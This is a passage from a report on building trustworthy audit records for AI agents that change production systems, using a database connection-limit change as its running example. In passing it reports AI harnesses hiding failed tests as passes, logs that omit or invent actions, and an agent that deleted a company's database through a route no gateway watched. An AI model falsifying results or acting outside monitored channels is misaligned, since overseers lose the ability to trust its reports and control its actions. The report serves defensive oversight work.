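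The proof also assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out but never invents any. The aider experiment shows that a harness can do both. Without this assumption, the harness log still can't be trusted on its own, because the auditor has even more possible histories to rule out. Violations also become harder to prove. A faulty harness could log an unapproved change that never happened, so the auditor would need independent evidence of the violation too.

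### Is the second writer accurate and independent?

Zhao's model relies on two assumptions about the second writer: it accurately records what passes through it, and the agent and its team can't alter what it writes. *Hearsay* shows how each assumption can fail.

In the study's early runs, the five harnesses inherited the login details for the ledger's database and could have added entries in the second writer's name, but none did. For the stricter test, the researchers gave each writer its own database account and confined each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

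The payments company can test its own set-up in a similar way. An engineer uses the credentials of `config-agent`, then those of `deploy-prod`, to try to switch off the provider's logging, delete a log entry, and reach the database by another route. Each attempt should fail and appear in the log. If any attempt succeeds, the provider's log isn't independent of the agent, no matter who hosts it.

The record's accuracy also needs checking. The study's logging software dropped some tool calls whose arguments it couldn't parse, and it crashed on one run with millions of unusual characters. The researchers checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the stricter test, and every copy matched. This is strong evidence that the ledger was accurate for that test, but it comes from one provider. When the researchers later added two more harnesses, the provider returned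 copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

A ledger can accurately copy a false message. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The part of the ledger that recorded model traffic therefore copied the false result. The other part logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed all 11 runs in which the harness hid a failure, and it raised no false alarms in 14 comparison runs. Where possible, a second writer should observe the action itself, because messages about it may already be false.

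What counts as "independent" depends on whom the reader suspects. A log run by another team protects the company against a faulty agent. A customer who suspects the company itself needs a log whose writer the company doesn't control, or at least a checkpoint of the log held by someone else.

### Four possible second writers

Each candidate observes a different part of OPS-412.

| Second writer | What it observes directly | What it can't show | Who could falsify its record |
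|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | The approval and the grant | Whether anyone used the grant, and what changed | The company's identity team |
| Gateway in front of the provider | Each request that passes through it, with its values | Requests sent by another route | The company's network team |
| Target system (the cloud provider) | Each settings change it accepts, by any route | Who approved the change, and who was using a shared account | The provider, or a company administrator with control of the log |
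| Service that signs receipts | The call it received and how it responded | Actions elsewhere, and anything that happens after its response | The service itself |

For OPS-412, the best pair is the authorization server and the cloud provider. The server can show that a person approved 400, and the provider can show that it received 400, so an auditor can compare the two without relying on the harness. A gateway also helps because it can block a request before it reaches the database, but its log can have gaps that the provider's log doesn't.

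### Receipts signed by the service

A provider's log is hard to use as evidence if the company can export it and edit the export. A receipt signed by the right party solves this problem. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent's own runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. If the model reports five search results and the receipt records three, a checker can catch the error. The receipts can't expose a false entry by the runtime, because the runtime holds the signing key. The Agent Authenticator's records are more independent, but its signing program also runs on the agent's side.

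Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the service that receives the call sign the receipt instead. His protocol, Sello, would work like this if the agent in OPS-412 called the cloud provider directly:

1. The agent presents its access token. The token contains the company's public encryption key, and the issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The provider changes the limit or refuses to.
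3. The provider writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the time, and "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.
5. The company computes a hash of the token, finds every receipt filed under that hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge such a receipt, because neither holds the provider's signing key. The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the company must also keep the original request to show that the request contained the number 400. "Success" here means only that the provider accepted the request.

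Sello's larger practical problem is that services have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulation, payment systems that require receipts, or customers willing to pay for them might give services a reason. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, which helps only if the action involved more than one. In case a service signs the same event twice, the company counts receipts as one event if their details match and their times fall within the same second.

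He also compares Sello with seven similar systems and concludes that the receiving service doesn't sign in any of them. This seems too strict, because by his own account one of them, Signet, lets the server that receives a call sign its response with its own key.

### What a transparency log adds

Sello's public log is a transparency log, which accepts new entries but lets nobody remove or change old ones unnoticed. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator can prove that a log of *n* entries contains a particular receipt by supplying about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. Anyone can combine these with the receipt to recompute the root. Outside witnesses can sign each new root, so that the operator can't show the company and its auditor different histories.

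The IETF has standardised a general design for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, RFC 9943) defines how a party registers a signed statement with a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, then records it and issues a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues' 2025 draft compares this to notarization and lists release approvals and deployment records among the statements companies might register. The payments company could, for example, set a policy that rejects any deployment record that doesn't refer to an approval.

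Some of the supporting standards are unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, editors are preparing the standard interface for publication, and a profile for one kind of receipt is still under review. When Figuera wrote in May 2026, no working group draft applied the design to agents' tool calls.

Registration makes it hard to backdate or quietly withdraw a statement. If someone edits the approval of OPS-412 a month later, the new version won't match the registered one. The log's clock also helps if someone steals a service's signing key. The thief can put any time on a forged receipt, but Sello uses the time the log recorded it and rejects any receipt recorded after the key's revocation.

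Registering a statement doesn't make it true. If the harness registers "limit is now 400, all tests passed", the log will preserve that sentence whether or not it is correct. The log also can't contain an event that nobody registered, so World 2 from the proof would look the same as before.

Even registered entries may not all reach the reader. Figuera points out that a log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. The company could guard against this by downloading the whole log, registering receipts in several logs, or using a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete. The first version of Sello does not guarantee completeness.

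*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that hash chains, cloud providers' digests, transparency logs and blockchains suit different trust models. A transparency log makes more sense when many parties who don't trust one another need to check the same records. If a company and its auditor are the only readers, sending the auditor a daily checkpoint gives much of the same protection against later edits, with far less infrastructure to run.

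### Is it worth the cost?

These records add little computing overhead. In *Hearsay*, the logging program added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger's essential contents took up 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and the full ledger as stored took up 2.78 times as much. Sello takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt, not counting the time to submit it to a public log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log of actions, so ten million events a day would need roughly 5 GB of storage per day.

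Staff time is likely to cost more. Someone has to write comparison rules for each log format, update them when a harness changes its format, and investigate every mismatch. Zhao limits this work by asking for a second writer only for each class of consequential action. Production databases are a good place to start because the cloud provider can already log changes to their settings, so the company only needs to add the comparison.

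### Secrets, personal data and retention

A second record, such as a ledger of model traffic, would also create another copy of any customer data or password that the agent read. Hu and colleagues warn that even their receipts, which tie claims to evidence, can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link activities. They call for access controls and limits on what companies collect and how long they keep it.

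The best protection is to record less. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a design in which most fields are identifiers, hashes and labels, and the full content stays in a separate store with its own controls.

However, hashing doesn't hide a value that can be guessed. A connection limit has only a few thousand plausible values, so anyone could hash each one and look for a match. Phone numbers can be recovered the same way. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret. For OPS-412, logging "400" in plain text is simpler, since the number isn't sensitive and a reader needs to see it.

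Encryption prevents observers of Sello's public log from reading the receipts, but they can still see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same token. This could reveal how often a company's agent uses a particular bank.

A tamper-evident log is supposed to keep everything, but a privacy rule may require the company to delete a customer's data. If the data is part of a hash-chained entry, deleting it breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing personal data elsewhere and putting only a hash, computed from the data and a random value, in the chain. It can then delete both the data and the random value without breaking the chain. A later reader could tell that an entry existed, but not what it contained.

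The company can't delete anything from a public log, so its only option is to destroy the decryption key. In Sello, this would make every past receipt encrypted to that key unreadable, and losing the key by accident would have the same effect. If the key leaks, everyone can read the old receipts, and the company can't withdraw them.

A company can delete the raw logs sooner if it compares the two accounts every day and keeps the results after the logs are gone. A later reader would then have to trust whoever ran the comparison, so it makes sense for someone outside the agent's team to run it and keep the results.

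### What if the agent avoids the gateway?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database called Railway's API directly, so a gateway set up only for approved tools would have missed the call. Signed receipts have a similar gap. Figuera concedes that if an agent calls no participating service, the agent's owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere.

The company can make this harder by blocking every other network route and letting only the gateway hold the production credential. This isolation can interfere with the agent's work. In one *Hearsay* test, the isolated harness couldn't download a file describing its model, so it fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after a single model call, and the researchers had to supply the limit by hand and repeat the test.

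For OPS-412, a simpler safeguard is to compare the company's approvals with the provider's log instead of the gateway's, because a change to the database's settings has to reach the database whichever route it takes. This doesn't work when the target is unknown, such as when an agent copies customer records to an outside website that nobody at the company has heard of. The company has no log from that website, so it has to rely on blocking the routes out.

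## What would one complete record look like?

The evidence about OPS-412 is spread across at least eight systems, from the ticket system to the monitor that reads the limit back. A company can link this evidence using its own format or one of those proposed in 2026. The proposed formats differ mainly in which pieces of evidence they link.

### Formats proposed in 2026

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for logging an agent's session. Each entry is written in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Twelve fields are mandatory, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, one of seven types of action (such as a tool call or a delegation), one of five outcomes, and a trust level. The trust level runs from L0, where the agent has no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both sides check each other's identity and look for revoked credentials. An entry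 marked L4 can still be false, because the trust level describes how well other systems verified the agent.

The entries form a hash chain. Before hashing, each program must put the entry in a standard layout, called JCS, so that differences in spacing or field order don't break the chain.

This log would omit some of the most important details of OPS-412. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores a tool's parameters only as a hash, so an auditor couldn't read the number 400 from the log. A tool call must name the tool, but the format has no field for the account or environment that the tool acts on.

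The format also has no entry type for a person's approval. Its "decision" type covers the agent's decisions. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent logs the decision "approve" for a £500 transfer, with a confidence of 0.97. A hurried auditor could mistake that entry for a human approval.

Sharif's March version let a company write the whole log after the event and still conform. The August version adds a field, `record_phase`, to show whether the writer made the entry before, during or after the action. It requires an entry beforehand for refusals, for decisions passed to a person, and for any change a high-risk AI system makes to an outside system. OPS-412 falls into none of these groups. The field also records only what the writer claims. In the worked example, an entry marked as written before a sanctions check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have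 known yet. An outside timestamp would be better evidence, but the draft makes it optional.

Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, starts from the authorization decision instead. AIMS lists seven things that an audit event must record but leaves the format open, and Munoz proposes a signed record called a Permit to hold them. A companion draft, *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026), defines it in detail. The Permit contains the decision (allow, deny or challenge), the agent, the policy and its version, and a hash of the authorised request. After the request goes out, the issuer signs a Closure Record with a hash of the request sent and hashes of the response. If *q* is the authorised request and *q*′ the one sent, a verifier checks that

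*H*(*q*) = *H*(*q*′)

Before hashing, the software removes credentials and values that change with every attempt, such as timestamps, so that a retry produces the same hash.

This is close to a bound approval, but the hash covers only the body of the request, not its address. Many services put the database's identifier in the address, so a body that contains only "connection limit 400" has the same hash whether it goes to production or staging. Munoz suggests also signing the full request, which his company's software doesn't yet do.

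The comparison is also weaker in practice because that software copies the second hash from the first. Just before sending a request, the software compares the actual request with the Permit and blocks it if they don't match, but it signs no separate record of this check. An auditor with both signed records can detect that someone has replaced one of them, but has to trust the software that the request sent was the approved one. Some Permits also never get a Closure Record, and nothing flags them. Munoz discloses all of this. When a customer sends its own requests, the software can label the result `caller_report_unverified`.

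Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts that no IETF working group has adopted. Munoz's company, Keel API, sells products in this area. It offers signed exports for auditors and reserves some features for its Business+ plans. Sharif presents his format as a way to meet EU AI Act duties that he says take effect in August 2026, but the amendment to the Act has postponed those duties.

Implementations exist, but most claims about them come from their makers. Keel publishes open-source software for issuing Permits and a program for checking them. It calls the checking program independent, but it wrote both. The Permits don't yet meet Munoz's own definition of SCITT statements, because the software doesn't produce the required kind of signature. Sharif thanks "independent implementers" without naming them. Cowper (2026) says in *IETF Agent Audit Trail* that a product called AgenticRail aligns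 with the March version. However, the sample receipt lacks two mandatory fields, the trust level and the reference to the previous entry, and Cowper says that a single missing field makes a record non-conformant.

In another individual draft, *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) argues that an operator can alter its own logs and proposes that an independent custodian hold a signed record of each action. Munoz suggests putting the Permit's identifier in that record, which would link the decision to the evidence of what followed.

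| Format | What it ties together | What OPS-412 would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | Each entry in a session to the one before | The value 400, the environment, the human approver |
| Permit and Closure Record | The authorised request to the request sent | The request's address, the human approver, the effect on the database |
| Audit context (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | Records by the user, the agent and the service about one task | The new value, the result, a way across the merge |
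| Custodian's record (Emirdag) | An action to a signed record outside the operator's control | The approval, from a separate record |

### The full record for OPS-412

The record below follows none of these formats. It assumes that run 8840 deployed only OPS-412, after a second engineer had approved the saved plan. All times are in UTC on 7 October 2026, and hashes are shortened to their first four characters.

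```
{
  "correlation_id": "chg-412-1",
  "request":    {"ticket": "OPS-412", "by": "engineer-27", "at": "13:40",
                 "asks": "production connection limit to 400"},
  "agent":      {"id": "config-agent", "for": "engineer-27",
                 "model": "model-a-2026-09", "session": "ses-2207"},
  "harness":    {"version": "4.2.1", "settings_hash": "81be"},
  "policy":     {"name": "production-change", "version": 12},
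  "approval":   {"grant": "gr-5521", "by": "engineer-44", "at": "14:10",
                 "issuer": "auth.payments.example", "action_hash": "a41f",
                 "target": "db-7c19e2", "expires": "15:00", "uses": 1},
  "credential": {"account": "deploy-prod", "token": "tok-91c4",
                 "run": 8840, "issued": "14:12", "expires": "14:22"},
  "target":     {"provider": "api.cloud.example",
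                 "account": "payments-live", "environment": "production",
                 "region": "Frankfurt", "resource": "db-7c19e2",
                 "limit_before": 200, "settings_version": 58},
  "artifact":   {"commit": "c7d2", "file_hash": "09ea"},
  "execution":  {"at": "14:13", "limit": "200 -> 400", "attempts": 1,
                 "grant": "gr-5521", "action_hash": "a41f",
                 "result": "accepted", "restart": "14:15"},
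  "outcome":    {"read_by": "db-monitor", "at": "14:25", "limit": 400,
                 "other_differences": [], "healthy_until": "15:25",
                 "peak_connections": 262},
  "rollback":   {"grant": "gr-5522", "restore_version": 58,
                 "tested": "2026-09-21", "used": false}
}
```

A program that the agent can't control assembles the record when the observation window closes, copying each value from the system that first wrote it. The record is an index to the original logs. If it differs from an original entry, the auditor should rely on the original and find out why.

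| Field | Writer | Question it answers | Entry it must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `correlation_id` | Ticket system | Which entries belong together? | The same value in the other logs |
| `request` | Ticket system | What did the engineer ask for? | The ticket number in the pull request |
| `agent` | Authorization server; harness for the model and session | Which agent and model prepared the change, and for whom? | The commit's author; the model provider's usage log |
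| `harness` | Harness | Which software ran the agent and wrote its log? | The company's list of approved versions |
| `policy` | Authorization server | Which rules applied that day? | The stored text of version 12 |
| `approval` | Authorization server | Who approved the change, and what exactly? | The action hash and target in `execution` and `target` |
| `credential` | Authorization server | Which credential made the change? | The token identifier in the provider's log |
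| `target` | Cloud provider; company inventory for the environment | Which system did the change reach? | The target in `approval` |
| `artifact` | Repository host | Which version of the file did the pipeline use? | The commit in the pipeline's log of run 8840 |
| `execution` | Pipeline for the attempts, grant and hash; provider for the rest | What did the pipeline change, and when? | The approved plan; the database's restart entry |
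| `outcome` | `db-monitor` | What resulted? | The new value in the approved plan; the database's startup entry |
| `rollback` | Authorization server for the grant; pipeline for the rest | How could the company undo the change, and did it? | The settings version in `target`; the report of the last test |

The harness supplies only the model version, the session and details about itself. The new value comes from the provider's log, which is consistent with Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed rule that a service should record the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it.

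### Damaging the record

To see how much each part of the record contributes, suppose the company claims, "On 7 October, every change that `deploy-prod` made to the connection limit of the production database had a person's grant for its exact value, and took effect." An auditor can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The intact record supports it, because the provider's complete log for the day lists one such change, the authorization server's complete log contains a grant for it, and `db-monitor` read 400 afterwards.

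Now damage the record in one place at a time.

1. **The approval exists only in the agent's interface.** The harness log contains a typed "yes", and the authorization server has no grant. Because the server's log is complete for that day, the verdict is *contradicted*. Someone may well have agreed to 400, but the company claimed that there was a grant.

2. **The target lacks its environment.** The verdict is *undecidable*. The hashes still match, but they would match equally well for an approved change to staging. The account's name, `payments-live`, suggests production, but a person chose that name and the account might hold other systems too. The company's inventory as it stood on 7 October would settle the question. Today's inventory might not, because someone may have relabelled the database since.

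3. **The correlation identifier is missing from every log.** The claim is still *supported*. The grant number and action hash link the approval to the execution, and the token identifier links the execution to the provider's entry. The auditor can match the monitor's reading by database and time, because the provider's log shows no other change to the limit that day. The search takes longer, and if the agent also left the ticket number out of the pull request, nobody can show which request led to the change. Without the grant number, hash and token as well, the auditor would have only timestamps to link the approval to the change, and the verdict would be undecidable.

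4. **The target's log shows an action that the agent's log lacks.** The provider lists a second change by `deploy-prod` at 14:31, from 400 to 600. The harness log alone would be a poor test, since the agent's run ended at the pull request and its log lacks even the approved change. But the pipeline's log doesn't contain the second change either, and the server has no grant for 600. The verdict is *contradicted*. Had the company made its claim only about changes by agents, the verdict would be undecidable, because a person could have used the shared account. The health measurements also lose most of their value, since those taken after 14:31 may describe a limit of 600.

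5. **The outcome is only the agent's statement.** The record ends with the agent's message that the limit is now 400. The provider's entry still shows that it accepted the new value, but not that the database used it, so the verdict is *undecidable*. Reading the limit today wouldn't help, because someone may have changed it since. The database's own startup entry from 14:15 would settle this part of the claim.

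A company can run the same exercise on its own records before an auditor does. Someone removes one entry from a copy of a record, and a colleague who wasn't involved in the change judges whether the rest still supports the claim. If the colleague says it does, they should be able to point to the entries that establish it. If they can't, they have probably filled the gap with an assumption.

### A shorter record for low-risk changes

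Suppose the agent had raised the same limit on the staging database, where a mistake would inconvenience a few engineers. A fixed rule classes such changes as low-risk and lets them through without a reviewer. The company might then keep only this:

```
{
  "correlation_id": "chg-398-1",
  "agent":      "config-agent",
  "allowed_by": "staging-change, version 7, rule 3",
  "token":      "tok-60d2",
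  "target":     "payments-test / staging / db-2b40f1",
  "commit":     "e19c",
  "change":     "limit 200 -> 400",
  "result":     "accepted 10:42"
}
```

Existing tools produce similar records. Microsoft's *Audit and Compliance*, part of the documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit, shows an audit entry with the resource, the outcome, the policy decision and an identifier that links it to other logs. A company using the toolkit would have to add the exact value and the environment if the entry didn't already include them.

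The shorter record still gives the exact change, the database, the credential and the rule that allowed it. These are cheap to collect and hard to reconstruct later. It gives up the following:

| Left out | What a reader can no longer do |
|---|---|
| A person's approval | Show that anyone considered this change |
| The requester | Find out who wanted it, except through the ticket |
| Model and harness versions | Find every change that a faulty version made |
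| Reading the limit back | Show that the database used the new limit |
| Health measurements | Tell whether the change caused a later fault |
| A tested rollback | Know in advance that undoing the change will work |

Disk space is a weak reason to accept these losses. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 log entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year, which costs very little to store. The shorter record mainly saves people work, because nobody has to review the change, set health thresholds for it or rehearse its rollback. Recording model and harness versions takes none of this work, so a company whose harness already logs them might as well keep them.

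The company can recover some of the lost evidence by sampling. If `db-monitor` reads the setting back after one in every 20 staging changes, chosen at random, the company learns roughly how often "accepted" means that a change took effect. It still can't tell whether any particular unsampled change did. Sampling also works poorly for rare failures. If one change in 1,000 goes wrong, the company would have to make about 20,000 changes, and sample 1,000 of them, before it could expect to see one failure.

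The larger risk is that the rule puts a change in the wrong class. Staging might hold a copy of real customer data, or someone might later copy the staging settings file to production. In the second case, production needs its own full record, because the staging entry shows only that the provider accepted the value for a different database. The rule also has to cover combinations of changes, since two settings that were harmless alone overloaded the database in run 8841.

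After a fault appears, the company can't turn a short record into a full one. It may find the harness log if it hasn't expired, and it can read the current limit. But if nobody approved the change or took measurements at the time, the company can't add them later. It therefore has to decide before the pipeline runs which record a change needs, and keep the full one whenever it's unclear which one the rule requires.
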